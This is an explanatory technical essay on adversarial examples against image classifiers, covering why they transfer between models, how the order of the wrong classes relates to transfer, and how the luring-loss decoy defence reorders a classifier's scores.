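# Reducing adversarial transferability by modifying a classifier's output ranking

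## Why do adversarial examples transfer between models?

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as cat, dog or truck. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and an attacker can make them choose the wrong class by changing a picture's pixels slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. These altered pictures are called adversarial examples. They often transfer, meaning that a picture altered to fool one network also fools a second network that the attacker has never examined. Keeping a model secret therefore gives it only limited protection, so researchers have looked for ways to prevent transfer. One family of defences changes how a model scores the classes it does not choose, without changing the class it chooses. Whether this can work depends on why separately trained networks make the same mistakes.

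### Scores, probabilities and rankings

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each class, its logit, which can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. For a model with C classes and logits z₁ to z_C, the probability of class i is

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C))

The softmax outputs are positive and add up to 1. A larger logit always gets a larger probability, so softmax never changes the order of the classes.

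Suppose model A, which has four classes, receives a photograph of a cat and produces the logits 4, 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 20.1, 2.7 and 1.0, which sum to 78.4. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives the probabilities for model A below. Model B receives the same photograph.

| Class | Model A: logit | Model A: probability | Model B: logit | Model B: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
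| Cat | 4 | 0.70 | 4 | 0.70 |
| Dog | 3 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Fox | 1 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Truck | 0 | 0.01 | 3 | 0.26 |

A model's output ranking orders the classes from highest to lowest score. The top class is the model's answer, and the second is the runner-up. Models A and B both answer "cat" with the same confidence, but the runner-up is dog in model A and truck in model B. Neither accuracy nor cross-entropy, the usual training loss, distinguishes them. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class, and it equals 0.36 for both models. The wrong classes can therefore be reordered without changing the answer.

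### How attackers build adversarial examples

*Teach Me to Trick* (2025), a paper on transfer and model distillation, credits Szegedy and colleagues with first making the weakness widely known, in 2014, and gives the standard definition. For a classifier f and an input x with true label y, an adversarial example x* is an input for which f(x*) ≠ y and whose distance from x stays within a budget. The budget, usually written epsilon, most often limits the change to any single pixel. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16/255 lets each pixel change by up to 16 levels. Other budgets limit the Euclidean length of the whole change or the sum of the absolute changes. Limiting the sum favours large changes to a few pixels.

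An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack is harder because the model must give a wrong answer chosen in advance.

Most attacks rely on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input: for each pixel, it gives the direction and strength with which a small change would raise the loss. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, and an attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does so in one step, moving every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

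x* = x + epsilon · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and pulls the image back within the perturbation budget whenever a step exceeds it. Momentum attacks also take many steps but follow a decaying running total of past gradients, which steadies the direction.

These attacks differ considerably in how well they transfer. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested them under the same conditions, using 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs, a budget of 16/255, and ResNet-50 as the source model, the network on which the attacker crafts the examples. The table gives the percentage of adversarial examples that each model misclassified. VGG-16 is an older convolutional network, and ViT is a vision transformer, which has a quite different design.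 Iterative FGSM is closely related to PGD, and GRA is a later gradient-based attack.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 |
| Iterative FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 |
| Momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 |
| GRA | 97.5 | 84.6 | 46.3 |

Increasing FGSM from one step to ten produces an attack that almost always succeeds on its source model, ResNet-50, but works less well on every other network, presumably because the extra steps exploit quirks of ResNet-50 that the others lack. Resisting transferred examples from iterative FGSM is therefore only weak evidence that a defence works, since those examples transfer badly anyway.

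High transfer rates can also mislead. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that an untargeted attack with a budget of 16/255 may damage the picture enough to lower any model's accuracy, even if the models share no weakness. They prefer a budget of 4/255 and count only pictures that every model under comparison classifies correctly before the attack. The figures in the table come from the larger budget, so some of the apparent transfer may be due to distortion alone.

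### What the attacker can reach

How much of this an attacker can do depends on access to the target model. There are four usual cases:

- With white-box access, the attacker has the architecture, the weights and the gradients, and can run PGD on the target directly.
- With score queries, the attacker submits inputs and reads the scores or probabilities of all the classes. Small changes in those numbers reveal which way to move.
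- With label-only queries, the attacker sees just the top class and has to search for the point at which it changes.
- In a transfer attack, the attacker sends no queries to the target at all. The attacker crafts examples on a source model, also known as a surrogate, and submits the finished result.

The last case requires surprisingly little data. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) trained target classifiers to separate handwritten 8s from 9s on 5,900 images, and trained surrogates on 5,900 different images without querying the targets for labels. The attacks transferred, and did so about as well when the surrogates were trained on only a fifth of that data.

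*TRS* (2021), a mathematical study of transfer between two models, counts an adversarial example as transferring only if both models classify the original picture correctly and the altered one incorrectly. The two models may make different mistakes if the attack is untargeted, but in a targeted attack both must output the attacker's chosen class.

### Similar gradients

One explanation of transfer follows from a short calculation by Demontis and colleagues. For a small perturbation, the rise in the target's loss is roughly the dot product of the perturbation and the target's gradient. The attacker does not have that gradient, and so moves along the surrogate's. If the budget epsilon limits the Euclidean length of the change, the best such step has length epsilon and points along the surrogate's gradient, and the target's loss rises by about

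epsilon × (length of the target's gradient) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker gets cos θ = 1. With a cosine of 0.5, a transferred example does half the damage of a white-box example of the same size, and with a cosine of 0 it does none, to this approximation.

The formula separates two often confused reasons why a target may resist a transferred attack. Small gradients also help it resist white-box attacks of this kind, while gradients that point in a different direction from the surrogate's protect it only from poorly aligned surrogates. Demontis and colleagues add another factor, the variability of the surrogate's loss. If retraining the surrogate on a fresh sample of data would move the peaks of its loss, the attacker has probably found a peak that the target's loss does not have. In their experiments, attacks from heavily regularised surrogates,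 which have smoother losses, transferred better on average.

The evidence for this account is decent. The cosine between two models' gradients correlated with how closely the transferred perturbation resembled the white-box one, and with how much of the white-box damage survived the transfer. The tests covered support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers and small neural networks, on the digits and on Android malware. But these were two-class problems, and most of the models were simple. The formula also doesn't cover some cases of transfer. Random forests have no gradients, but examples crafted on most of the other digit classifiers fooled them at small budgets. In one tree, the decision depended on whether a pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

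In *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019) tested whether changing the angle between two models' gradients changes transfer, which a correlation alone can't show. They trained pairs of networks with a penalty on the cosine between their gradients and report that transfer within each pair fell significantly. But they calculate that if the two gradients are at right angles, an attacker who holds both models can fool both with only twice the perturbation by stepping along the average of the gradients. Since the original perturbation was imperceptible, doubling it may not hinder the attacker much. This attack is ruled out only if the gradients point in opposite directions.

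*TRS* adds the objection that two models' decision boundaries can be extremely close together while their gradients are at right angles almost everywhere, if the boundaries are jagged enough. A low cosine between the gradients at the original picture is then weak evidence of what happens a few steps away. Its theorems require the gradients to differ and both models to be smooth, meaning that their gradients change slowly as the input changes. For smooth models, the guaranteed minimum of targeted transfer rises as the gradients become more similar. This minimum has the form C − k√(1 − S), where S is the lowest cosine between the two models' gradients over all inputs and C and k are positive constants.

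### Shared non-robust features

All this leaves a puzzle. Why should two networks with different designs, trained on different samples, have aligned gradients at all? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, locate the cause in the data. By a feature they mean any function that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. For a problem with two classes, labelled y = −1 and y = +1, they define:

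- A feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is at least some ρ > 0, so that f correlates with the label.
- A useful feature is robust if the average of y · f(x + δ) is still at least some γ > 0 when an attacker picks the worst permitted change δ for every input.
- A feature is useful but non-robust if it meets the first condition, with ρ clearly above zero, and fails the second for every γ ≥ 0.

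Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not. If the data contain faint patterns that predict the class, different networks will tend to learn the same ones, so a perturbation that reverses those patterns will fool them all.

In their main experiment, they took each training picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and picked a new class for it. They perturbed the picture slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to the new class, then gave it that label. To a person the resulting training set looks mislabelled: a picture of a dog carries the label "cat". Yet a network trained only on this set classified 63.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. To check that this was not due to robust information leaking into the perturbations, they ran a second version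 in which every picture of a given class was assigned to the same wrong class, so that the visible content of the training set pointed to the wrong answer. The network still reached 43.7%, so the perturbations must have carried patterns that also predict the class of unaltered pictures.

The evidence linking non-robust features to transfer is weaker. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the second kind of data set, built with a ResNet-50, and found that adversarial examples from a ResNet-50 transferred most often to the architectures that learned most from that data. We would expect this if the models shared non-robust features, but five architectures is a small sample. Ilyas and colleagues also note that adversarial examples may have other causes.

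Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, seriously qualify the theory. They found that the same kind of non-robust features were nearly useless under self-supervised training, in which a network learns from pictures without labels, for example by filling in hidden patches. On CIFAR-10, in the worst case over four ways of training, non-robust features kept 31% of the usefulness of the full pictures, while robust features kept 79%. Adversarial examples transferred easily between three different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when both were ResNet-50s. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a way of training. This is mildly encouraging for efforts to reduce transfer, because a designer can change the training objective but cannot easily change the data.

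Other work fits the view that what a model has learned affects transfer more than its architecture does. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred weakly between networks of identical architecture when only one had undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), and more strongly between adversarially trained networks of different architectures. Architecture still has some effect, since *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that even ordinary attacks transfer strongly between some closely related models, such as a small and a larger vision transformer.

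Attackers can also use robust models to make adversarial examples that transfer. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, argue that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a cat's whiskers. They report that adversarial examples made on robust classifiers transfer better than those made on standard ones. *RobustBlack* (2024), using extremely robust models, found that they transfer worse when the target is not robust.

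The gradient account and the feature account are compatible. Two models that rely on the same brittle patterns in the same way will have similar gradients, so shared features may explain the similarity in gradients. Neither account is generally accepted. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) say there is still no consensus on why adversarial examples exist. They propose that networks are vulnerable because they store more features than they have neurons, so the features interfere with one another. In their toy models, changing how much the features overlapped changed how vulnerable the models were. They could not run that test on a real network, and their experiments measure vulnerability, not transfer.

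### Keeping the answer and changing the rest

On either account, transfer depends on both models. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from experiments on programs that detect faked images, and warns that a low transfer rate may mean that the two models are mismatched, not that the target is robust. A mismatch can still help a defender. If the model the attacker can access differs enough from the protected model, adversarial examples built on the first will fail on the second, even though the protected model is no stronger than before.

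Changing the output ranking is one way to create such a mismatch. In the cat photograph example, an attacker might have access to model B but be targeting model A. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss pushes each wrong class up in proportion to its probability, so an attack on B pushes truck up with a weight of 0.26 and dog with a weight of 0.01. Truck trails cat by only one point in model B but by four in model A. A perturbation that makes B classify the photograph as a truck might therefore leave A still classifying it as a cat. Ordinary users of either model would not notice that the rankings differ.

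The defences in this family all keep the top class but change the order or scores of the others, to lead the attacker towards errors that the target does not make. The luring loss uses a decoy placed in front of a hidden model, while ensemble methods apply the idea among several models that vote together. Even partial success could be useful because, as Adam and colleagues note, a defender who runs two models can treat disagreement between them as a sign of attack.

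In the cat example, an untargeted attack can still transfer, because any wrong prediction from model A is enough. If the perturbation aimed at truck happens to lower A's score for cat by slightly more than one point and leaves its score for dog unchanged, A predicts dog and the attack has transferred.

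## Does the order of the wrong classes affect transfer?

Changing the ranking can reduce transfer only if attacks on ordinary models favour classes that the source model already ranks highly, and fail more often on target models that rank those classes lower. Experiments on undefended models support this fairly well for targeted attacks, but the evidence for untargeted attacks is much weaker.

### Which wrong class does an attack reach?

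Some attack losses other than cross-entropy also favour highly ranked classes. Zhang, Benz and colleagues, in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, give an example with three classes, the first of which is the true one. The logits are 1, 0.2 and −1.2, which give probabilities of 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07. The table shows the direction each loss would move the logits if the attacker could adjust them directly.

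| Loss | True class | Runner-up | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.36 | +0.29 | +0.07 |
| Carlini–Wagner | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Relative cross-entropy | −0.67 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

The Carlini–Wagner loss compares the true class only with the highest-scoring wrong class, so that is the only wrong class whose logit it raises. Relative cross-entropy, devised by Zhang and colleagues, subtracts the average cross-entropy over all classes from that of the true class, so it raises every wrong class's logit equally, regardless of rank. An attacker who suspects that a model's ranking is misleading can therefore switch to a loss that ignores it. The ranking may still have some influence, because the attacker can change the logits only by changing pixels, and some logits respond more to those changes than others.

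None of this tells us how often an attack actually ends in the runner-up class. Three measures track how an attack moves a class through the ranking:

- Interest class rank is the rank, after the attack, of the class the attacker cares about. In an untargeted attack this is the true class, and in a targeted attack it is the chosen class.
- Old label new ranking is the rank, after the attack, of the class that the model predicted before it.
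- New label old ranking is the rank, before the attack, of the class that the model predicts after it.

Suppose a model ranks the classes for a photograph as cat, dog, fox, truck, and an attack changes the order to fox, cat, dog, truck. The old label, cat, now has rank 2, and the new label, fox, had rank 3 before the attack. The interest class rank is 2 if the attack was untargeted and 4 if it targeted truck.

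The belief that untargeted attacks mostly end in the runner-up class, the one the model originally ranked second, is based on how the losses work. Direct evidence would be the share of successful untargeted attacks that end in that class (a "new label old ranking" of 2), but the two main studies of which wrong classes models choose, described below, do not report it.

The evidence on what happens to the true class is better. Zhang and colleagues introduced a measure called interest class rank and found that when the true class ranks lower on the source model, it tends to rank lower on the target too. They crafted examples on a ResNet-50 from 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs with a budget of 16/255. After 20 small steps, the true class had an average rank of only about 15 out of 1,000 on the target models, and larger steps raised this number to about 40. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in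 *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested five networks on 100 ImageNet photographs and often found the true class just below the top. ResNet-101 correctly classified 38% of the examples they crafted on GoogLeNet and kept the true class among its top five for 71%, so the true class ranked second to fifth in about a third of cases.

### Do two models make the same mistake?

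Liu and colleagues also measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer on images they both misclassified, using untargeted adversarial examples crafted on VGG-16. The share ranged from 13% to 40% across pairs, and was highest for two ResNets, neither of which was used to craft the examples. Between VGG-16 and each of the other four networks, it was 17% to 23%.

Random guesses among the 999 wrong classes would match about 0.1% of the time, but the chance baseline should be higher because some classes attract many adversarial examples. VGG-16 gave 15% of the altered pictures the label "jigsaw puzzle", and ResNet-50 gave it to 12%. If the two models had picked their most frequent wrong labels independently at the reported rates, those labels would have produced matches only about 2% of the time, so chance does not explain the agreement. Still, about four in five of the shared failures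 between VGG-16 and another network involved two different wrong classes, so most of this untargeted transfer did not depend on the models choosing the same one.

The perturbations in that experiment were large, typically changing each pixel by about 23 levels. Random noise of about that size reduced the five networks' accuracy to between 67% and 86%, while the examples from VGG-16 reduced the other networks' accuracy to between 5% and 22%. Damage to the picture therefore explains some of the failures, but not most.

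Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) studied this more systematically in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They kept only pictures that both the source and target models classified correctly and whose altered versions fooled the source. A target is "unfooled" if it still gives the true class. It makes the "same mistake" if it gives the source's wrong class, and a "different mistake" if it gives another wrong class. They used 2,000 test pictures from each of three ten-class data sets, Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10, and STL-10 (larger photographs). The attacks took one step or ten, and were either untargeted or targeted. The target models included networks of other designs, retrained copies of the source, and the source itself at earlier stages of training.

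Most adversarial examples that transferred caused the same mistake in both models. The rate of same mistakes correlated with the total fooling rate at above 0.99, but I'd expect a high correlation almost by construction, since one makes up most of the other.

 That correlation therefore does not show that a shared ranking causes transfer.

Comparisons between nearly identical models are more informative. In targeted one-step attacks on STL-10, the rate of different mistakes was about 20% even between networks that had the same architecture and starting weights and differed only in random details of training, such as the order of the data. On CIFAR-10, larger perturbations caused the models to make the same mistake more often, but the rate of different mistakes stayed level or rose.

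The number of classes probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. With ten classes, there are only nine wrong answers, while many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are similar to each other. Waseda and colleagues also tested 100 variants of aircraft, and found that after an untargeted one-step attack, the two models' different mistakes tended to be aircraft from the same manufacturer. Two models that make different mistakes may therefore still be predicting classes from the same group of similar ones.

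To explain why models make different mistakes, the researchers extend the theory of non-robust features from Ilyas and colleagues. One perturbation can contain faint patterns of several classes, and two models may give those patterns different weights. They repeated the relabelling experiment with CIFAR-10 pictures, this time perturbing each picture so that a ResNet-18 would choose one random class and a VGG-16 another. This worked for 95% of the pictures. They then labelled one copy of the training set with the ResNet's classes and another with the VGG's. A new VGG-16 classified 54% of unaltered test pictures correctly after training on the first copy and 71% after training on the second. A new ResNet-18 reached 51% with the first but only 10% with the second, which is no better than guessing. Most other combinations did clearly better than guessing, so the pictures usually did contain useful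 patterns of both classes. The experiment also shows that an attacker with white-box access to two models can fool both at once, even into choosing different classes.

### Targets chosen by rank

Rank matters much more when the attacker needs one particular wrong answer. Liu and colleagues chose target classes far in meaning from the true class. Another network classified at most 4% of the examples crafted on the first network as the target class, and ranked the target in its top five for at most 11%.

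In *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment*, Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021) varied the rank of the target class. For each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs, they ranked the classes by the model's confidence on the unaltered photograph and targeted the class ranked 2nd, 10th, 100th, 500th or 1000th. Their attack alters the photograph until the activity in an inner layer of the source model statistically resembles that produced by a picture of the target class. The table gives the results, in per cent, for the strongest version of the attack, with DenseNet-121 as the source model and ResNet-50 as the target model.

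| Original rank of target class | Success on ResNet-50, all examples | Success on ResNet-50, examples that fooled DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 37.98 | 44.90 |
| 10th | 21.10 | 26.01 |
| 100th | 11.20 | 14.66 |
| 500th | 5.12 | 6.74 |
| 1000th | 1.74 | 2.15 |

Transfer success falls by a factor of more than 20 from the runner-up to the last class. Judging by the two columns, the attack fooled DenseNet-121 on roughly 76% to 85% of the pictures at every rank, so low-ranked classes were harder to transfer but not much harder to reach on the source. The runner-up's advantage also held for other models. Across twelve source-target pairs, the same attack succeeded on 16% to 38% of pictures when aimed at the runner-up and on 0.3% to 7% when aimed at a random class.

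This is the best evidence that the ranking contains information about transfer, but Gao and colleagues changed the target class, not the models' rankings. A highly ranked class usually resembles the true class. As they point out, it is easier to make a model mistake a cat for a dog than for an aeroplane. The resemblance could explain both the high rank and the easy transfer. If so, moving "dog" to the bottom of the ranking might not make it any harder to get a cat misclassified as a dog.

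### A different error is still an error

Defences that reorder the wrong classes can succeed in two ways, which are easy to confuse because the target model disagrees with the source model in both. The target may classify the adversarial example correctly, or it may still misclassify the example but choose a different wrong class from the source.

Counts from Waseda and colleagues show the difference. They ran targeted attacks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with VGG-16 as the target model. They crafted one set of adversarial examples on a ResNet-18 alone and another on the ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121 together.

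| Outcome | Crafted on ResNet-18 | Crafted on both networks |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 not fooled | 414 | 1,988 |
| ResNet-18 fooled, VGG-16 correct | 3,910 | 1,954 |
| ResNet-18 fooled, VGG-16 makes a different mistake | 250 | 216 |
| ResNet-18 fooled, VGG-16 makes the same mistake | 426 | 842 |

A defender could run ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on the same inputs and raise an alarm whenever they disagree. In the first set, 4,586 examples fooled ResNet-18. The alarm would catch 4,160 of them (91%), but VGG-16 classified only 3,910 (85%) correctly. Both models were wrong on the other 250 that the alarm would catch.

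If a new ranking turned all 426 same mistakes into different mistakes, the alarm would catch every example, but VGG-16's accuracy on them would stay at 85%. Accuracy would rise to 95% only if VGG-16 predicted the true class for those 426 pictures. Turning same mistakes into different ones helps a system that can reject a suspicious picture or refer it to a person, but is of little use to one that has to act on VGG-16's answer. Likewise, a higher disagreement rate under the luring loss doesn't by itself show that accuracy has improved.

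An attacker can reduce disagreement by attacking several models at once. In the second set, adding DenseNet-121 nearly doubled the number of same mistakes, although the examples fooled ResNet-18 less often. Liu and colleagues found a larger effect on ImageNet. When they crafted targeted examples on four networks together, the fifth gave the chosen class for 11% to 46% of them, compared with at most 4% for examples from a single network. Using several models presumably favours patterns that they share, so a ranking peculiar to one source model would have less influence.

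### What would follow from changing the ranking?

Two models that have learned similar features will probably rank the wrong classes similarly and also share adversarial examples. Similar rankings would then correlate with transfer even if the ranking had no effect on it. The correlation would still help predict which attacks will transfer, but a defender could not use it to determine whether changing the ranking will stop them.

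Changing the order of the wrong classes does not necessarily affect transfer. Suppose we add a final step to any classifier, keeping its top class but shuffling the scores of the rest. The ranking changes, but the predicted class stays the same for every image, so any finished adversarial example that fooled the original classifier also fools the modified one. The shuffle can reduce transfer only by misleading an attacker who uses the altered scores to craft examples. To protect the model further, training would have to change the decision boundary between the right class and the wrong ones.

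Two models may have similar boundaries around the correct class even if they assign different classes beyond them. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* that the decision boundaries of different models lie close together in arbitrary directions, not just in adversarial ones. Liu and colleagues similarly found that, around one photograph of an anemone fish, the regions that the five networks classified correctly had closely aligned edges. Just beyond the edge, along the direction of VGG-16's gradient, all three ResNets classified the image as "orange", but their labels differed farther out. An untargeted attack only needs to cross the edge, so differences farther out do not protect against it. Liu and colleagues' map covers only one photograph, so it cannot establish how common this pattern is.

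Rankings also cannot explain why adversarial examples sometimes transfer better in one direction than the other. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* compared 18 ImageNet models in 306 ordered pairs and found that examples from VGG-16 transferred very well to Inception-v2, while examples from Inception-v2 transferred poorly to VGG-16. The agreement between two models' rankings is the same in both directions, so something else must produce the difference.

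A direct test would train models that differ as little as possible except in their rankings. Experiments with redefined classes partly do this. The test would count how often the target answers correctly as well as how often the models disagree. It would also include attacks such as relative cross-entropy, because a defence that works only against losses that follow the ranking misdirects the attacker without making the target harder to fool.

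## How does the luring loss change a model's class ranking?

The luring loss trains a small network to change how a trained classifier ranks the wrong classes while keeping its predicted class the same. *Luring Transferable Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2021) presents this as a form of deception. The attacker can access only a decoy model, and the adversarial examples they craft on it ideally fail on the hidden model behind it. The method first appeared in *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* (2020).

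### A small network in front of a frozen one

The defender starts with a trained classifier, M, and never changes its weights. In front of M the defender places the luring component, P, a network that takes a picture and outputs an array of the same size. M then classifies that output instead of the original picture. Together the two networks form the decoy, T:

T(x) = M(P(x))

P doesn't control the logits directly, so it can change T's ranking only by changing M's input. For a photograph of a cat, P has to output something that M still classifies as a cat but gives an unusually low score for dog. This is similar to what an attacker does, except that P has to keep the top class the same. The defender can also remove P at any time to get the original M back.

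Bernhard and colleagues set two aims for P:

- **Prediction neutrality:** T and M predict the same class for any unaltered picture.
- **Adversarial luring:** if an altered picture fools T, M gives it a different class from T. In the best case M gives the true class, and the altered picture is then "inefficient".

Adversarial luring therefore includes cases where M also makes a mistake, but a different one. Bernhard and colleagues report the disagreement rate and the rate of inefficient examples separately, so readers can tell the two outcomes apart.

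Training P requires pictures but no labels, because M's own predictions replace the true classes. A company that bought M without its training data could still build a decoy for it. But P also learns to preserve M's errors. If M mistakes an unaltered picture of a fox for a dog, the loss is lower when T makes the same mistake.

According to the abstract of *Luring Transferable Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moëllic and Dutertre, 2021), the method needs access only to the target model's predictions. These are enough to calculate the loss if they include the scores that identify the runner-up. But to train P by ordinary gradient descent, the defender must also pass gradients back through M, which requires access to M's weights.

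### The loss, term by term

For a picture x, let α be the class that M predicts and β be M's runner-up. Write t with a subscript for the logit that T gives a class. The loss for that picture is

L = −λ (t_α − t_β) + max(0, t_c − t_α)

where c is T's highest-scoring class other than α, and λ (lambda) is a positive number that the defender chooses.

The first term decreases as T's score for α rises relative to its score for β, so minimizing the loss pushes the α score up and the β score down. M's ranking determines which two classes are compared, but the size of the gap between M's own scores does not affect the term. As a result, T learns to give a low score to β, the class that M ranks as the most likely alternative to α.

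The second term is a hinge, a function that stays at zero up to some limit and then rises in a straight line. It is zero as long as α has T's highest score. Otherwise, it equals the highest score minus α's score. This term is necessary because the first term compares α only with β, so a different class could score highest without affecting the first term.

In their slides for two talks in 2021, Bernhard and colleagues define c differently, as T's second-highest class. The two definitions agree when α is T's highest class. But if α is second, then c is α itself, so the hinge is zero and T isn't penalized for its wrong answer. If α is third or lower, the hinge as printed raises it only as far as second. Bernhard and colleagues label this term "compulsory for prediction neutrality", which the printed version could not ensure, so they almost certainly mean the highest class other than α.

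Each training step then works as follows:

1. Run a batch of unlabelled pictures through M alone, and note the top class and the runner-up for each.
2. Run the same pictures through P and then M to get T's logits.
3. Calculate the loss for each picture and take the average.
4. Adjust P's weights to lower the average, leaving M's weights as they are.

The loss trains T directly for prediction neutrality, but it contains nothing that measures adversarial luring. No step uses an adversarial example. The loss only changes the ranking on unaltered pictures, in the expectation that this will change how attacks behave.

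### A worked example

Suppose M gives a photograph of a cat logits of 8 for cat, 6 for dog and 1 for truck, so α is cat and β is dog. The table uses the intended hinge to compare three states that T might reach during training.

| State of T | Cat, dog, truck | Cat minus dog | Hinge | Loss | Loss at λ = 1 | Loss at λ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old ranking | 5, 4, 1 | 1 | 0 | −λ | −1 | −0.15 |
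| New ranking | 6, −3, 4 | 9 | 0 | −9λ | −9 | −1.35 |
| Wrong answer | 3, −6, 5 | 9 | 2 | 2 − 9λ | −7 | 0.65 |

The new ranking has the lowest loss for any positive λ. It keeps cat first, moves dog from second to last, and puts truck second.

The choice of λ matters if P can't reach that state. At λ = 1, the wrong answer has a lower loss than the old ranking, because eight extra points of gap outweigh a two-point deficit. The two losses are equal at λ = 0.25, and at λ = 0.15 the old ranking has the lower loss.

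With the printed definition of c, the hinge would also be zero for the wrong answer. Its loss would then be −9λ, the same as for the new ranking, so training would not favor the state in which T is right.

The softmax confidence in cat is almost the same before and after the change. M assigns 0.88 to cat, 0.12 to dog and less than 0.001 to truck. With the new ranking, T assigns 0.88 to cat, 0.12 to truck and about 0.0001 to dog. But an attacker who uses the cross-entropy loss on T will push truck's score up and almost ignore dog, even though in M dog's score is only two points below cat's and truck's is seven points below.

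### What the loss leaves open

Both terms push α up, so they would not need balancing if P could set each of T's logits independently. They conflict only because P has to change the logits by changing the picture. Cats and dogs share features such as fur, so a change that lowers M's score for dog may well lower its score for cat too, and truck may end up ahead of both. λ determines how much the gap must grow to offset each point by which cat trails, from one point at λ = 1 to nearly seven at λ = 0.15.

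The luring loss is designed to reorder the logits, but it pushes down only one wrong class, M's runner-up, and doesn't specify the order of the rest. If M ranks the classes for a photograph as cat, dog, fox, truck, then T can satisfy the loss with cat, fox, truck, dog. The attacker's most likely wrong class is now fox, which M ranks third, so the attack may still push the image toward a class that is fairly plausible under M.

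This problem should grow with the number of classes. Demoting a single class will probably do less on ImageNet than on a dataset with ten classes, because ImageNet's 1,000 classes leave plenty of close alternatives. As a rough guide, the attacks that Gao and colleagues aimed at the 10th-ranked class still transferred about half as often as those aimed at the second-ranked class.

The hinge term also has no margin, so the penalty disappears once cat's score equals the next class's, and T may keep the right answer by only a very small lead. Such a decoy would be easy to fool, but that is not necessarily a drawback, since the defender wants attacks to succeed on T and then fail on M. The first term has no lower bound, so training can keep reducing the loss by lowering dog's score even after dog is ranked last and the ranking no longer changes.

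### Why should a new ranking redirect attacks?

The case for luring uses the theory of robust and non-robust features from Ilyas and colleagues. Because T consists of P followed by M, any feature f that M computes appears in T as f(P(x)). To fool T, an attacker has to find a small perturbation that reverses some feature of this form. The perturbation then has one of three effects on M:

- If f is robust in M, no permitted perturbation can reverse it, so the attack fails as far as that feature is concerned.
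- If f is non-robust in M, the perturbation may still miss it, because a change that reverses f(P(x)) need not reverse f(x).
- If the perturbation reverses both f(P(x)) and f(x), it can fool M as well.

The first two cases are possible because P can change which part of the picture a feature depends on. Suppose f measures the brightness of one patch, and P fills that patch using pixels from elsewhere in the picture. An attack on T will then alter those other pixels, which won't affect M because M uses the original patch.

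The argument so far applies to any network placed in front of M and does not involve the ranking. Bernhard and colleagues add the claim that reordering the classes makes T and M "rely on different concepts". The idea is that if T scores dog low on a picture where M scores it high, T must be using different features, or using the same features differently. The whole argument depends on this step, which they present as an intuition and a goal, not a proven result. The step in turn assumes that adversarial examples transfer because models learn similar brittle features, which is a hypothesis from Ilyas and colleagues.

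A new ranking does not guarantee different features. Suppose M is a linear classifier, whose logits are weighted sums of the pixels, and P adds a fixed pattern to the picture. The pattern then adds a constant to each logit. If the constants are −2 for cat, −9 for dog and +3 for truck, M's scores of 8, 6 and 1 become 6, −3 and 4 in T, which is the new ranking from the worked example. Yet T and M have identical gradients, and their features differ only by constants. P would need a different pattern for pictures of dogs, because this one would make T misclassify them, but it could keep the pattern nearly constant over the small range that an attacker explores around each picture.

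Even in this case, some attacks would fail against M. A perturbation that lowers cat by 1.1 points and raises truck by 1.1 makes T answer truck, with 5.1 points against 4.9, while M still answers cat, with 6.9 against 6. But the protection is fragile. If the perturbation instead lowers cat by 2.1 and leaves the other scores unchanged, T answers truck and M answers dog. The attacker has fooled both models, but the example counts as a success for adversarial luring because their answers differ.

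The relative cross-entropy loss of Zhang and colleagues, which raises all the wrong classes equally, would do even better. In T, cat leads truck by two points, and in M, it leads dog by two points. If the attacker could change the logits exactly as this loss specifies, the perturbation that closed one lead would also close the other.

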